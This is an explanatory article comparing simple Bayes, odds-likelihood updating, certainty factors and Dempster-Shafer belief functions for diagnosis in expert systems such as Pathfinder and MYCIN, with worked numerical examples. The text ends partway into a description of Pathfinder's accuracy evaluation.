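# Dempster-Shafer belief functions, Bayesian updating and odds-likelihood updating for diagnosis in expert systems

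## The diagnosis problem and the three updating methods

A diagnostic expert system is a program that helps its user identify the disease behind a patient's symptoms, or the fault behind a machine's, using knowledge that its builders collected from specialists. The program holds a list of possible diagnoses and a list of possible findings, which are observed values of symptoms, tests or features. It also holds numbers that link the two lists, such as how often patients with a given disease show a given finding. An updating rule uses the findings that the user reports to rank the diagnoses and calculate how strongly the evidence supports each one. Three rules with a long history in the field are Bayes' theorem with independent findings, the multiplication of odds by likelihood ratios, and the combination of Dempster-Shafer belief functions. These rules can give different answers even when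 they use the same expert's numbers.

One example is Pathfinder, a system for diagnosing diseases of the lymph node, which researchers at Stanford University and the University of Southern California began developing in 1983. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) describes a version with more than 60 diseases and more than 130 features. The program starts by listing the diseases with their probabilities, given only that a surgeon has removed a lymph node for examination. Physicians call such a list a differential diagnosis. In the paper's sample consultation, the pathologist first reports that follicles, which are round clusters of immune cells, fill more than 90 per cent of the tissue section, and the program revises the list. The pathologist adds that the follicles lie back to back and show prominent polarity, and the program revises it again. When the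 pathologist asks for advice, the program recommends looking for monocytoid cells, another kind of immune cell. The pathologist reports that these are prominent, and only one disease remains on the list, the early phase of AIDS.

According to Heckerman and colleagues, pathologists make two kinds of error. They misread or overlook a feature under the microscope, or they see the features correctly but combine them badly. An updating rule can help only with the second kind. In a study of almost 9,000 cases of malignant lymphoma, expert lymph-node pathologists had to change the general pathologists' diagnoses of certain diseases in as many as 65 per cent of cases. That figure includes both kinds of error, so it does not measure how much a better updating rule alone could reduce error.

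### Probabilities and odds

A small example introduces most of the vocabulary. *Introduction to Probability Theory*, by Lucas and van der Gaag, uses liver cirrhosis as the diagnosis and jaundice, a yellowing of the skin, as the finding. Suppose, with figures chosen for easy arithmetic, that in a population of 100,000 people, 100 have cirrhosis, 30 of those 100 have jaundice, and 500 people in total have jaundice from any cause.

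The *prior* probability of a diagnosis is its probability before any findings about the patient are known. For cirrhosis it is 100 in 100,000, or 0.001. The *likelihood* of a finding under a diagnosis is the probability that a patient with that diagnosis shows the finding, here 30 in 100, or 0.3. The *posterior* probability is the probability of the diagnosis once the finding is known. Of the 500 people with jaundice, 30 have cirrhosis, so the posterior is 0.06.

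Likelihood and posterior are easy to confuse, and in this example they differ by a factor of five. Bayes' theorem connects them. Writing P(d) for the prior, P(f | d) for the likelihood of finding f under diagnosis d, and P(f) for the overall probability of the finding,

P(d | f) = P(f | d) × P(d) / P(f).

With the numbers above, this gives 0.3 × 0.001 / 0.005 = 0.06, the same answer as counting people. The theorem is useful because the available information is usually about P(f | d), while the physician wants P(d | f). As Lucas and van der Gaag point out, a medical textbook describes a disease by the signs that a typical patient shows.

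Counts of this kind are rarely available for a whole expert system. The 1992 version of Pathfinder contains more than 14,000 probabilities, some of them around one in a million, and Heckerman and colleagues judged that measuring them all would take too much time and money. They therefore treat a probability as a person's degree of belief, which an expert can state for a single case, as well as a frequency over many repetitions. The same arithmetic applies to both.

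*Odds* are another way of writing a probability. If p is the probability of a diagnosis, its odds are p / (1 − p). Odds of O correspond to a probability of O / (1 + O). For example, a posterior of 0.06 corresponds to odds of 0.06 / 0.94, or about 0.064.

Odds are naturally used with the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of a finding if the diagnosis is true divided by its probability if the diagnosis is false. In the example, 470 of the 99,900 people without cirrhosis have jaundice, a proportion of about 0.0047. The likelihood ratio of jaundice for cirrhosis is therefore 0.3 / 0.0047, or roughly 64. A finding raises the probability of the diagnosis if the ratio is above 1, lowers it if the ratio is below 1, and leaves it unchanged if the ratio is exactly 1. Even with a ratio of 64, cirrhosis remains improbable here because the disease is so rare in the population.

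The diagnoses on a list are *mutually exclusive* if no more than one of them can be true of a case. Diabetes and pneumonia are not mutually exclusive, since a patient can have both. The diagnoses are *exhaustive* if at least one of them must be true. A list for jaundice that contained only hepatitis and cirrhosis would not be exhaustive, because gallstones can also cause jaundice. If the diagnoses are both mutually exclusive and exhaustive, their probabilities sum to 1.

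Exclusivity reduces the possibilities for 60 diseases from 2 to the power 60, which is more than a billion billion combinations, to 60 if exactly one disease is present. Heckerman and colleagues defend the assumption for lymph nodes because diseases that occur together almost always appear in different nodes or in different regions of the same node. They also consider exhaustiveness reasonable, given how many diseases Pathfinder covers. Exhaustiveness is riskier in a smaller system because, if the patient's disease is missing from the list, the probabilities must still sum to 1 and will all go to wrong diagnoses.

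The last term is *conditional independence*. Two findings are conditionally independent given a diagnosis if, among patients who have that diagnosis, knowing whether one finding is present does not help to predict the other. In symbols,

P(f1 and f2 | d) = P(f1 | d) × P(f2 | d).

If 30 per cent of cirrhosis patients have jaundice and 50 per cent have a swollen abdomen, independence given cirrhosis means that 15 per cent have both. The condition applies only within each disease group. The two findings may still be correlated in the population at large, because cirrhosis makes both more common.

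Without this assumption, an expert would have to supply a probability for every combination of findings under every disease, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Lucas and van der Gaag calculate that with it, m yes-or-no findings and n diagnoses need only m × n likelihoods and n − 1 priors. They also say that the assumption generally fails in practice.

Pathfinder's builders knew that some features depend on each other even within a single disease. In certain lymph-node diseases, for example, abundant follicles make it much more likely that the disease has partly or completely destroyed the sinuses, the channels between them. *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (Heckerman, 2013; first presented in 1988) describes a simple remedy for some dependencies, using the example of necrosis, the death of tissue. The extent of necrosis in the node is closely related to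 its distribution, so the builders merged the two into one feature with four possible values, such as "extensive and focal", to prevent any rule from counting the same evidence twice. Merging works for a pair of features but becomes impractical for many weak dependencies among a hundred features, because each added feature multiplies the number of merged values.

### Where the three methods come from

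The use of Bayes' theorem in computer diagnosis starts with *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis* (Ledley and Lusted, 1959), a *Science* article on logic, probability and value theory in physicians' reasoning. A later commentary, *Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis Revisited*, ranks it as the most important article in the field before 1960. Heckerman and colleagues credit the 1959 article with proposing what they call the simple-Bayes model: Bayes' theorem over mutually exclusive and exhaustive diagnoses, with findings independent given each diagnosis. Over the next fifteen years or so, researchers built programs based on this model for heart disease, acute kidney failure and acute abdominal pain. Several diagnosed more accurately than experienced physicians. The programs were small, however, and in the early 1970s critics argued that the independence assumption would do more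 damage as the domains grew. Consistent with this, one group of investigators found that the accuracy of a simple-Bayes system fell significantly as they added features, and they traced the fall to violations of conditional independence.

Odds-likelihood updating entered expert systems through rules of the form "if this evidence, then that hypothesis", which many systems used to store knowledge in the 1970s. The builders of these systems needed a number for the strength of each rule, and Duda, Hart and Nilsson (1976), in *Subjective Bayesian Methods For Rule-Based Inference Systems*, proposed a probabilistic way of providing one. Adequate statistical samples did not exist, so the numbers had to come from human experts, and the method included adjustments for the inconsistencies that collections of such judgements usually contain. Its best-known application was PROSPECTOR, which SRI, a research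 institute in California, built to advise geologists in the early stages of investigating a drilling site. *PROSPECTOR* (Hart, Duda and Einaudi, 1978) describes how the program represented models of ore deposits as networks of inference rules. SRI credits the program with predicting a previously unknown molybdenum deposit in Washington State.

The developers of MYCIN, a Stanford program for diagnosing and treating bacterial infections, faced the same problem at about the same time. Their experts' rules used phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to". The developers recall in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* that they first tried to treat the weights on these rules as probabilities, then gradually abandoned this. They settled on certainty factors, numbers from −1 to +1 that express how much a finding changes belief in a hypothesis. An internal memo of January 1976 discussed five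 alternative versions of the model and favoured one that would have used prior probabilities again, much as PROSPECTOR did. Nobody implemented it, mainly because MYCIN was already performing well, but also for lack of time.

Belief functions came from statistics. Arthur Dempster published the basic ideas in 1967 and 1968, and Glenn Shafer developed them into a general theory in his 1976 book *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*. In *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, Gordon and Shortliffe trace special cases of Dempster's rule for combining evidence to much earlier work. They find the case of a question with two possible answers in a 1764 book by Johann Heinrich Lambert, and a narrower case, in which both pieces of evidence support the same single hypothesis, in Jakob Bernoulli's work of 1713. The earliest expert-system applications they cite date from 1981.

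Dempster-Shafer theory attracted researchers in medical AI because it can represent evidence that supports a group of diagnoses without favoring any one of them. In Gordon and Shortliffe's example, a laboratory smear shows that an infection is gram-negative, which places the organism in one of the two broad classes of bacteria distinguished by a standard stain but does not identify it. Gordon and Shortliffe also preferred the theory's mathematical basis to that of certainty factors, which they called ad hoc, though they had not yet implemented the theory in MYCIN. The Pathfinder group did build a version of their system on it. Heckerman and colleagues mention that many AI researchers adopted special cases of the theory for a more practical reason, believing that full decision theory would require too much computation. A poor result for one of these special cases therefore does not necessarily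 count against Shafer's theory as a whole.

All three approaches were known by the time RAND, the American research organisation, documented how expert systems handled inexact knowledge. RAND listed subjective Bayesian reasoning, measures of belief and disbelief of the kind MYCIN used, and Dempster-Shafer theory.

### How the methods divide belief

The most basic difference between the methods is how they assign belief to the diagnoses. Gordon and Shortliffe use the example of a patient with jaundice and four possible causes: hepatitis, cirrhosis, gallstones and pancreatic cancer. A test indicates that the problem is inside the liver. This favours hepatitis and cirrhosis over the other two causes, but does not help to choose between them.

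Simple Bayes spreads a total probability of 1 over the four diagnoses. The test moves probability from gallstones and cancer to hepatitis and cirrhosis, and the method immediately divides it between those two. Since the test fits both equally well, they keep the ratio they had in the priors. Each diagnosis has a definite probability at every stage.

Odds-likelihood updating treats the case as four separate yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is hepatitis and whether it is cirrhosis. It compares each diagnosis with its own negation, and nothing in the multiplication links the four answers. When Heckerman applied the method to Pathfinder, the resulting probabilities did not sum to 1, and he had to rescale them.

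A belief function can assign part of the belief to the pair "hepatitis or cirrhosis" without dividing it until another finding separates the two. It can also assign belief to the full list of four diseases, which amounts to withholding judgement. Each share of belief is called a mass. Gordon and Shortliffe argue that a Bayesian who splits the belief equally between hepatitis and cirrhosis treats ignorance as knowledge that the two are equally probable. This objection is reasonable when nobody knows how common the diseases are, but where good case records exist, a Bayesian can use the recorded frequencies instead.

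### A running case

A case with three diagnoses and two findings is small enough to work by hand under each method. The diagnoses d1, d2 and d3 are mutually exclusive and exhaustive, and the patient shows both findings, F1 and F2.

| Diagnosis | Prior | Likelihood of F1 | Likelihood of F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| d2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| d3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The first row means that half of all such patients have d1, and that 80 per cent of patients with d1 show F1 and 30 per cent show F2. The priors sum to 1, as they must, but the likelihoods in a column need not, because each entry describes a different group of patients. The two findings favour different diagnoses, since F1 is most common under d1, while F2 is twice as common under d2 as under d1.

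Simple Bayes needs only these figures and the assumption that F1 and F2 are independent given each diagnosis. The likelihood ratios for odds-likelihood updating can be calculated from the table, because a patient who does not have d1 must have d2 or d3, and the priors give the proportions. The table does not determine the masses for a belief function, so whoever builds the system has to choose whether to ask the expert for them directly or, as Heckerman did for Pathfinder, calculate them from the same priors and likelihoods.

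## Getting the numbers from an expert

For the running case, simple Bayes needs eight numbers from the expert. Two are priors, from which the third follows, and six are likelihoods, one for each diagnosis and finding. Odds-likelihood updating needs the same two priors and six likelihood ratios. After a single finding, each ratio and its prior give a posterior for that diagnosis, and the three posteriors must sum to 1. An expert who states the ratios one at a time can easily produce a set that could not be true of any group of patients.

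PROSPECTOR's experts had a similar problem with priors, according to *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (Heckerman, 2013; first presented in 1985). The system's rules formed chains in which one conclusion served as evidence for the next, so the prior of the later conclusion followed from the prior of the earlier one and the strength of the rule. The experts had to state both priors, and the two were often inconsistent.

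With belief functions, the expert may put mass on any set of diagnoses except the empty one. Three diagnoses form seven such sets: three single diagnoses, three pairs and the full list. In general, n diagnoses form 2^n − 1 sets, so ten diagnoses form 1,023, and the expert has to consider them again for every finding. In practice, most of the masses would be zero. For the test that places a jaundice patient's problem inside the liver, an expert might put 0.6 on "hepatitis or cirrhosis", 0.4 on the full list and nothing on the other sets.

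According to Heckerman and colleagues, Pathfinder's builders kept the number down with a stricter rule that let the expert put mass only on single diseases and on the full list. This made the method manageable, but the expert could no longer support a group of diseases, an ability that had been the theory's main attraction for medicine.

The counts below leave out any number that follows from the others because a set must sum to 1.

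| Method | What the expert states | Running case | Each added finding, with 60 diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | Priors and likelihoods | 8 | 60 |
| Odds-likelihood updating | Priors and likelihood ratios | 8 | 60 |
| Certainty factors | One factor per rule | Up to 6 | Up to 60 |
| Belief functions, any set | Masses | Up to 12 | More than a billion billion |
| Belief functions, single diagnoses and full list only | Masses | Up to 6 | Up to 60 |

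Even at 60 numbers per finding, a system can need thousands of numbers. Heckerman (1991), in *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, reports that a simple-Bayes version of Pathfinder with 60 diseases and 112 features needed 16,620 numbers, which the expert supplied in 35 to 40 hours, or about one every eight seconds. A later version dropped the assumption that all features are independent given the disease, and it needed 74,854. The expert stated only 13,736 of these, in 39 hours, because he grouped the diseases for which a feature had the same probability and gave one set of numbers per group.

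### Frequencies and evoking strengths

The Pathfinder team originally planned to copy the scoring procedure of INTERNIST-1, a program for diagnosis across all of internal medicine, rather than collect probabilities. The procedure used two numbers for each pair of a disease and a finding. The *evoking strength* measured how strongly the finding suggests the disease, and the *frequency* measured how often patients with the disease show the finding. Bharat Nathwani, Pathfinder's expert pathologist, gave both numbers for every pair on a scale from 0 to 1.

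The team then decided to combine the evoking strengths by Dempster's rule and at first ignored the frequencies. Nathwani objected and, as Heckerman recalls, kept insisting that his frequencies were much more reliable than his evoking strengths. So the team went back to the INTERNIST-1 procedure and concluded that a frequency is the likelihood P(f | d), while an evoking strength is close to the posterior P(d | f) after that one finding. They discarded Nathwani's evoking strengths, calculated new ones from his frequencies by Bayes' theorem, and used the results as masses.

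An evoking strength was easy to misinterpret. Heckerman and colleagues' 1992 article describes it as the degree to which the disease causes the finding to be present, which is nearer to a frequency than to a posterior. If the people who built the system could describe the number in two different ways, an expert answering thousands of questions could probably shift between them too.

The running case suggests why frequencies are easier to state than evoking strengths. The frequency of F1 under d1 is 0.8. Since 50 per cent of all patients have d1 and 54 per cent show F1, the evoking strength is 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.54, or 0.74. Suppose another clinic's patients are 20 per cent d1, 30 per cent d2 and 50 per cent d3. The frequency is still 0.8, because d1 looks the same under the microscope in either clinic, but the evoking strength drops to 0.48. To state an evoking strength directly, the expert has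 to take into account how common each disease is and how often each of the others produces the same finding.

Heckerman and colleagues cite the decision researcher Max Henrion's explanation that the likelihood of a finding given a disease is a stable property of the disease, while the reverse probability depends on how common that disease and its competitors are. They also cite the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people are usually more comfortable judging how likely an effect is given its cause than the reverse. INTERNIST-1's developers had noticed something similar.

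Likelihood ratios have the same problem. Nathwani found them much harder to assess than likelihoods, so Heckerman calculated them for the Pathfinder comparison. He remarked that it would be interesting to repeat the study with an expert willing to state them directly. He does not say why they were hard to assess, but the denominator is a likely cause. It is the probability of F1 in patients who do not have d1, and those patients are a mixture of people with d2 and people with d3. In the running case, this probability is 0.28 and the ratio is about 2.9. If d2 and d3 exchanged their priors, the ratio would rise to about 3.6, even though the prior of d1 and the probability of F1 given each disease would stay the same.

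Nathwani preferred to give frequencies, but his early ones had serious faults. Heckerman reports in the 1991 book that Nathwani was too ready to assign a probability of 0. In preliminary tests, the program misdiagnosed more than 10 per cent of cases because an unlikely but possible finding had ruled out the correct disease. Nathwani had also assessed all the features of one disease before moving to the next, and only afterwards realised that he strongly preferred to compare one feature across all the diseases. He reassessed the entire set in that order, paying particular attention to rare events.

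Nathwani could also rarely reproduce a probability to more than one significant figure. As a result, two diseases that should have had the same probability for a feature received slightly different ones, and the program treated the difference as evidence. Grouping the diseases helped. For example, the amount of dead tissue in a node depends mainly on how aggressively the disease progresses, so similarly aggressive diseases could share one set of numbers. In an informal check of about ten features, he preferred the grouped numbers every time, though he could tell which were which.

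The priors received less attention. In the first probabilistic version of Pathfinder, Heckerman and colleagues simply gave every disease the same prior.

### Why MYCIN's builders avoided probabilities

MYCIN's builders wanted to ask experts for one number per rule. A rule interpreted probabilistically needs at least two, such as a prior and a posterior, and some of the team thought a sounder theory was not worth the extra work for the experts. Edward Shortliffe, who designed the certainty-factor model with Bruce Buchanan, listed the broader objections to probability from that period in his foreword to Heckerman's book. Researchers objected to the errors from assuming conditional independence, expected great difficulty in assessing many conditional probabilities and revising large tables of them, and feared that rigorous calculation would take too much computation.

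Shortliffe and Buchanan did define the certainty factor in terms of probability. For a finding that supports a hypothesis, it is the rise in probability divided by the largest rise possible:

CF = (P(h | e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h)).

For a finding that counts against the hypothesis, the certainty factor is the fall in probability divided by the prior, with a minus sign. When the prior is very small, the formula for supporting findings gives almost the same number as the posterior, and MYCIN's builders used this to defend leaving priors out. The identity of an infecting organism has many possible values, each with a small prior. But MYCIN also applied certainty factors to yes-or-no questions, where one answer must have a prior of at least 0.5. If a finding raises a probability from 0.5 to 0.8, the certainty factor is 0.6, so an expert who reports the posterior of 0.8 gives too high a number.

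The wording of the questions did not prevent this mistake. According to Heckerman, experts answered questions such as how strongly they believed the hypothesis given the evidence, which measures a level of belief, or how strongly the evidence confirmed it, which measures a change in belief. Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, describes MYCIN's estimates as reflecting the tendency of evidence to prove or disprove a hypothesis, which is closer to a change in belief.

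The developers admit in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* that a factor of 0.2 could mean either that the probability rose by a fairly precise amount or that the rule's author was only 20 per cent sure of any association. Some factors also included the harm of missing a disease. The rules gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* in burned patients because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. A builder who uses probabilities can store the chance of the infection and the harm of missing it separately, and correct one without changing the other.

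Heckerman found a more basic fault in the definition, which is that it makes the final probability depend on the order of the findings. For a hypothesis with a prior of 0.4, a supporting finding with a factor of 0.7 raises the probability to 0.82, and an opposing finding with a factor of −0.5 then lowers it to 0.41. In the opposite order, the probability falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76. MYCIN's combining formula gives the same result in either order, so an expert could not learn from the definition what the program would do with the number.

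Heckerman's remedy was to redefine the factor as a function of the likelihood ratio. The expert could then state the probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true and if it is false, and the program would calculate the factor. Alternatively, the expert could assume the hypothesis has a probability of one half before the finding and state its probability afterwards. Under one version of the new definition, the factor is twice this second probability minus 1, so 0.85 gives 0.7. Both methods are still open to ordinary errors of judgement, since people tend to stay too close to the starting probability and avoid answers near 0 and 1.

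MYCIN's advice did not depend on precise certainty factors. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reports that in 1979 William Clancey and Gregory Cooper rounded every factor in the program to a coarser scale and ran ten meningitis cases again. With only 0, one third, two thirds and 1 available (and the same steps for negative factors), the list of suspected organisms stayed the same in five cases and the recommended treatment in nine. With only 0, one half and 1, the list changed in nine cases, but seven of the ten patients would still have received the same drugs. MYCIN's developers attribute this stability partly to the fact that one antibiotic often covers several organisms, and they add that most of the program's conclusions depended on a single rule. A program that has to name one disease from dozens of findings lacks both advantages.

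MYCIN treated a conclusion as unknown unless its certainty factor exceeded 0.2. Victor Yu, the physician who wrote the meningitis rules, gave weak evidence factors as small as 0.05, which were supposed to add up past this cutoff. In e-mails from February 1976, Clancey objected that nobody had a reliable sense of how 0.05 differed from 0.1. Jan Aikins, another member of the group, worried that if the team defined the numbers exactly, specialists elsewhere would disagree with the values, and the team would spend time on factors that it could have spent adding medical knowledge.

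By 1991 Shortliffe had changed his mind about probability, writing in the foreword that Heckerman's work had convinced him that formal probabilistic methods were practical in expert systems. Critics had objected that these methods needed too many numbers, but Heckerman's work on Pathfinder showed that the numbers could be obtained, at least from one cooperative expert who already knew some decision theory.

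### An experiment with coloured blocks

Whether people give better certainty factors than probabilities is a question for an experiment, and Mitchell, Harp and Simkin (2013; first presented in 1987), in *A Knowledge Engineer's Comparison of Three Evidence Aggregation Methods*, ran one. They needed experts of equal skill and a subject in which they knew the true probabilities, so they trained their own experts on an artificial task. The "diagnosis" was the colour of a block and the "finding" was its shape. Blocks came up at random in these proportions:

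| Colour | Squares | Circles | Triangles | All shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 | 96 | 36 | 132 |
| Red | 48 | 16 | 36 | 100 |
| Gold | 24 | 32 | 36 | 92 |

Each of 54 college students went through 324 trials. In each trial, the student saw a shape and guessed colours until one was right. A circle was strong evidence for green, a square ruled green out, and a triangle left the three colours equally likely. By the last 81 trials, the students needed about 1.4 guesses for a square and about 1.5 for a circle. The best possible averages were 1.33 and 1.44.

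Mitchell and colleagues assigned 18 students to each method and trained them beforehand to state the numbers it needed. The Bayesian group estimated how common each colour was and what fraction of the blocks of each colour had each shape. The MYCIN group gave a number from −1 to +1 for how much each shape changed their belief in each colour. The Dempster-Shafer group gave a lower and an upper bound on the fraction of each shape that had each colour. The students gave these estimates four times, once after every 81 trials, and the researchers built a small expert system from each student's answers. The groups did not differ significantly in guessing skill, so differences between the systems should come from the numbers and the way each method used them.

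In one test, every system had to pick which of two colours was more likely given a shape. After 81 trials, the MYCIN systems were right 85 per cent of the time, the Dempster-Shafer systems 75 per cent and the Bayesian systems 70 per cent. After all 324 trials, the figures were 93 per cent for MYCIN, 95 for Dempster-Shafer and 85 for Bayes. The Bayesian systems also did slightly worse when they played the students' guessing game. Both differences were statistically significant.

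The result changed when the systems had to combine evidence. Mitchell and colleagues gave them samples of 2 to 80 shapes from a bag in which every block had the same colour. The Bayesian systems improved fastest as the samples grew. The MYCIN systems stopped improving at about five shapes, which the researchers could not explain. The Dempster-Shafer systems did well with both small and large samples. The differences were small, and none was significant until 40 blocks, when the gap between Bayes and MYCIN became significant.

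Mitchell and colleagues call these results far from conclusive and doubt that a few hundred trials with blocks produce the same kind of judgement as a lifetime of medical practice. They also think it matters that the differences were small, because Buchanan and Shortliffe had concluded that experts could not supply accurate Bayesian numbers at all. The students supplied numbers accurate enough to build systems that were nearly as good as the others on one finding and better on many.

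The design of the task probably helped both the MYCIN systems and simple Bayes. The three colours were about equally common, at 41, 31 and 28 per cent of the blocks, so the MYCIN systems lost little by having no priors. Lymph-node diseases differ far more in how common they are. In the bag test, each shape was a separate draw from blocks of one colour, so the draws were independent given the colour. Simple Bayes assumes this kind of independence, which real findings often lack. The Dempster-Shafer group never had to put mass on a pair of colours, so the experiment did not test whether people can do this reliably.

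The direction of the questions matters most for comparing these students with Nathwani. For 324 trials the students saw a shape and guessed a colour, which taught them what fraction of squares are red (two thirds). The MYCIN and Dempster-Shafer questions went in the same direction. The Bayesian group had to estimate the reverse, what fraction of red blocks are square (48 per cent), which they had never practised. Pathologists learn much of their subject from descriptions of how each disease looks, so the Bayesian question may well be the familiar one for them. Mitchell and colleagues tested only one form of question for each method. A fourth group of students, asked for the probability of each colour given each shape, would have shown whether the Bayesian systems did worse because students had to give probabilities or because the questions were reversed.

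## Combining findings with simple Bayes

Once the expert has stated the priors and likelihoods, simple Bayes needs only ordinary arithmetic. For a patient who shows both F1 and F2, Bayes' theorem gives

P(d | F1 and F2) = P(d) × P(F1 and F2 | d) / P(F1 and F2).

The expert never stated P(F1 and F2 | d), the probability that a patient with the diagnosis shows both findings. If the findings are independent given each diagnosis, it equals P(F1 | d) × P(F2 | d), and the expert did state both of those. The denominator needs no new numbers either. Since every patient has exactly one of the diagnoses, the proportion of all patients with both findings is the sum of the numerators for d1, d2 and d3. For findings f1 to fn, the general formula is

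P(dj | f1, …, fn) = P(dj) × P(f1 | dj) × … × P(fn | dj) / S,

where S is the sum of the same product over all the diagnoses. In the running case, S is 0.202.

| Diagnosis | Prior × likelihoods | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.594 |
| d2 | 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.072 | 0.356 |
| d3 | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.050 |

F1 is twice as common under d1 as under d2, and F2 is twice as common under d2 as under d1. Together, the two findings therefore leave the ratio of d1 to d2 at its prior value of 5 to 3. Their only effect is to make d3 much less likely.

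A program can also take the findings one at a time. After F1 alone, the posteriors are 0.741, 0.222 and 0.037. If the program uses these as the new priors and adds F2, it gets the figures in the table. The order of the findings does not matter. An unexamined feature contributes no factor to the product. A likelihood of zero eliminates a diagnosis whatever the other findings are.

### Counting the same evidence twice

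Suppose the program lists F1 under two names, and the pathologist, who has seen it once, reports both. Simple Bayes then multiplies by the likelihood of F1 twice, although the second report adds no evidence. The products for d1, d2 and d3 become 0.096, 0.0288 and 0.001, and the posterior of d1 rises from 0.594 to 0.763, while d2 falls to 0.229 and d3 to 0.008. If F1 had five names and the pathologist reported them all, the posterior of d1 would reach 0.964.

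Double counting can also change which diagnosis ranks first. If the pathologist reports F2 twice instead of F1, d2 moves ahead of d1, with 0.513 against 0.428.

*Induction of Selective Bayesian Classifiers* (Langley and Sage, 2013; first presented in 1994) examines the same problem in programs that learn their probabilities from example cases. If a feature has a perfect copy, its likelihood is multiplied in twice, which gives it twice the influence of any other feature. In one of the paper's examples, the right answer depends on whether at least two of three features are present. Simple Bayes can learn this rule perfectly, but if one feature has a copy, the program gets one of the eight possible cases wrong however many examples it learns from.

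Repeated evidence justifies more confidence when each report brings new information. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* (2024) describes a test for a rare disease in which a single positive result means almost nothing. Repeating the test enough times still settles the diagnosis, provided the results are independent given the patient's true condition. A second reading of the same slide would probably not be independent, because whatever misled the first reader could also mislead the second.

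Most related findings lie between a copy and an independent observation. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which applies Bayesian updating to evidence about consciousness, uses Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. Two different newspapers that relied on the same wire report would give him more evidence than two copies of one paper, but less than two independent reports.

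Simple Bayes often ranks patients well even when its probabilities are too extreme. In *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization*, Garcia, Noriega de la Colina and colleagues (2026) tested a version of it on records of diabetes, breast tumours and heart disease. It gave a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher probability than one without it 80 per cent of the time for diabetes, 98 per cent for breast tumours and 92 per cent for heart disease. The calibration slope, which is 1 for well-calibrated probabilities and lower for probabilities too close to 0 and 1, was 0.53 for diabetes, 0.16 for breast tumours and 0.50 for heart disease.

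Garcia and colleagues did not test whether dependent findings caused the overconfidence, but the breast tumour data make it likely. The breast tumour program used 30 measurements from the same images, including the radius, perimeter and area of the same structures, and it had the best ranking and the worst slope. Fitting a correction to cases with known diagnoses raised all three slopes above 0.8. Such a correction makes the probabilities less extreme but generally doesn't change their order, so it would not return d1 to first place after F2 is reported twice. It also requires records of many diagnosed patients, which are hard to collect for 60 diseases.

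### Changing the list of features or diseases

Merging two dependent features into one, as Pathfinder's builders did with the extent and distribution of necrosis, avoids assumptions about how they are related. The expert states how often each combination occurs in each disease, and the program multiplies by one likelihood instead of two.

A merged feature needs few values when many of the combinations are impossible or irrelevant. Heckerman's 1991 book illustrates this with nucleoli, small bodies inside the nucleus of a cell. Pathfinder had separate features for their number, size and location, each with three values, so a merged feature could have needed 27 values, but five were enough. For example, if a cell has no nucleoli, size and location don't apply, and a single prominent nucleolus always lies in the centre. The Pathfinder team merged about ten groups of features this way.

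Simple Bayes can give wrong probabilities when the list of diseases combines subtypes that should be separate. Necrotizing lymphadenitis, an inflammation that kills lymph-node tissue, has two subtypes. One always shows necrosis and sometimes shows many plasma cells (a type of immune cell), while the other may lack necrosis but never shows many plasma cells. A node with many plasma cells and no necrosis therefore cannot have either subtype. Suppose that the subtypes are equally common, that 40 per cent of the first show many plasma cells, and that 40 per cent of the second lack necrosis. A program that lists them as one disease will give each finding a probability of 20 per cent and multiply the two to get 4 per cent, when the true probability of the combination is zero. Here the independence assumption makes the evidence against the disease too weak, which is the opposite of double counting.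 Listing the subtypes separately corrects the error.

Langley and Sage left some features out. Their program starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that most improves its accuracy on the example cases, until any further addition would lower accuracy. This raised accuracy noticeably on three data sets where simple Bayes had done badly (votes in the US Congress, mushrooms and chess endgames), and did not reduce it on three others, including breast cancer. The drawback for Pathfinder is that leaving out a feature because it partly repeats another can lose information, since that feature may still help to separate two rare diseases.

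### Belief networks

Charniak reported in *The Bayesian Basis of Common Sense Medical Diagnosis* (1983) that critics of Bayesian methods thought the only way to avoid an impossible number of probabilities was to make "absurd statistical independence assumptions". A belief network is a compromise, because its builder can decide for each pair of findings whether to assume independence.

A belief network is a diagram with one node for each uncertain quantity and arrows that show which quantities depend directly on which others. Each node has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. In a simple-Bayes model, the only arrows run from the disease to each finding. If two findings are related even among patients with the same disease, the builder adds an arrow between them, and the expert states how likely the second is with and without the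 first.

Suppose the running case has a third finding, G, which is as common as F1 under each diagnosis and tends to occur with it. Among patients who already show F1, the probability of G is 0.9 under d1, 0.8 under d2 and 0.7 under d3. The network multiplies the three products in the table by these numbers, which raises the posterior of d1 from 0.594 to 0.626. Simple Bayes would instead multiply by F1's probabilities a second time, as if G were independent of F1 given the diagnosis, and raise the posterior of d1 to 0.763. If G were only another name for F1, its probability given F1 would be 1 under every diagnosis, and the network's posteriors would not change.

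The Pathfinder team first tried to draw such a network in 1986 and failed, because Nathwani was uncomfortable judging which features depended on each other across the whole range of diseases. Heckerman then divided the task. Nathwani linked the diseases that pathologists easily confuse, and for each linked pair he drew a small network of only the features that help tell the two apart. For one pair of Hodgkin's diseases, four features were enough. A program then joined the small networks into a large one. This work took about 35 hours. The large network was also slower to use. It usually produced the probabilities in under a second, but it took almost 20 minutes for some features of the lymphoid cells, which were connected to many others.

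### What false independence cost in Pathfinder

Heckerman and Nathwani (1991) compared the network with a simple-Bayes version in *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* to find out whether the network was worth the effort. They call the simple-Bayes version Pathfinder 1 and the network Pathfinder 2. In his book, Heckerman calls these programs Pathfinder III and IV, respectively, and uses I and II for earlier systems.

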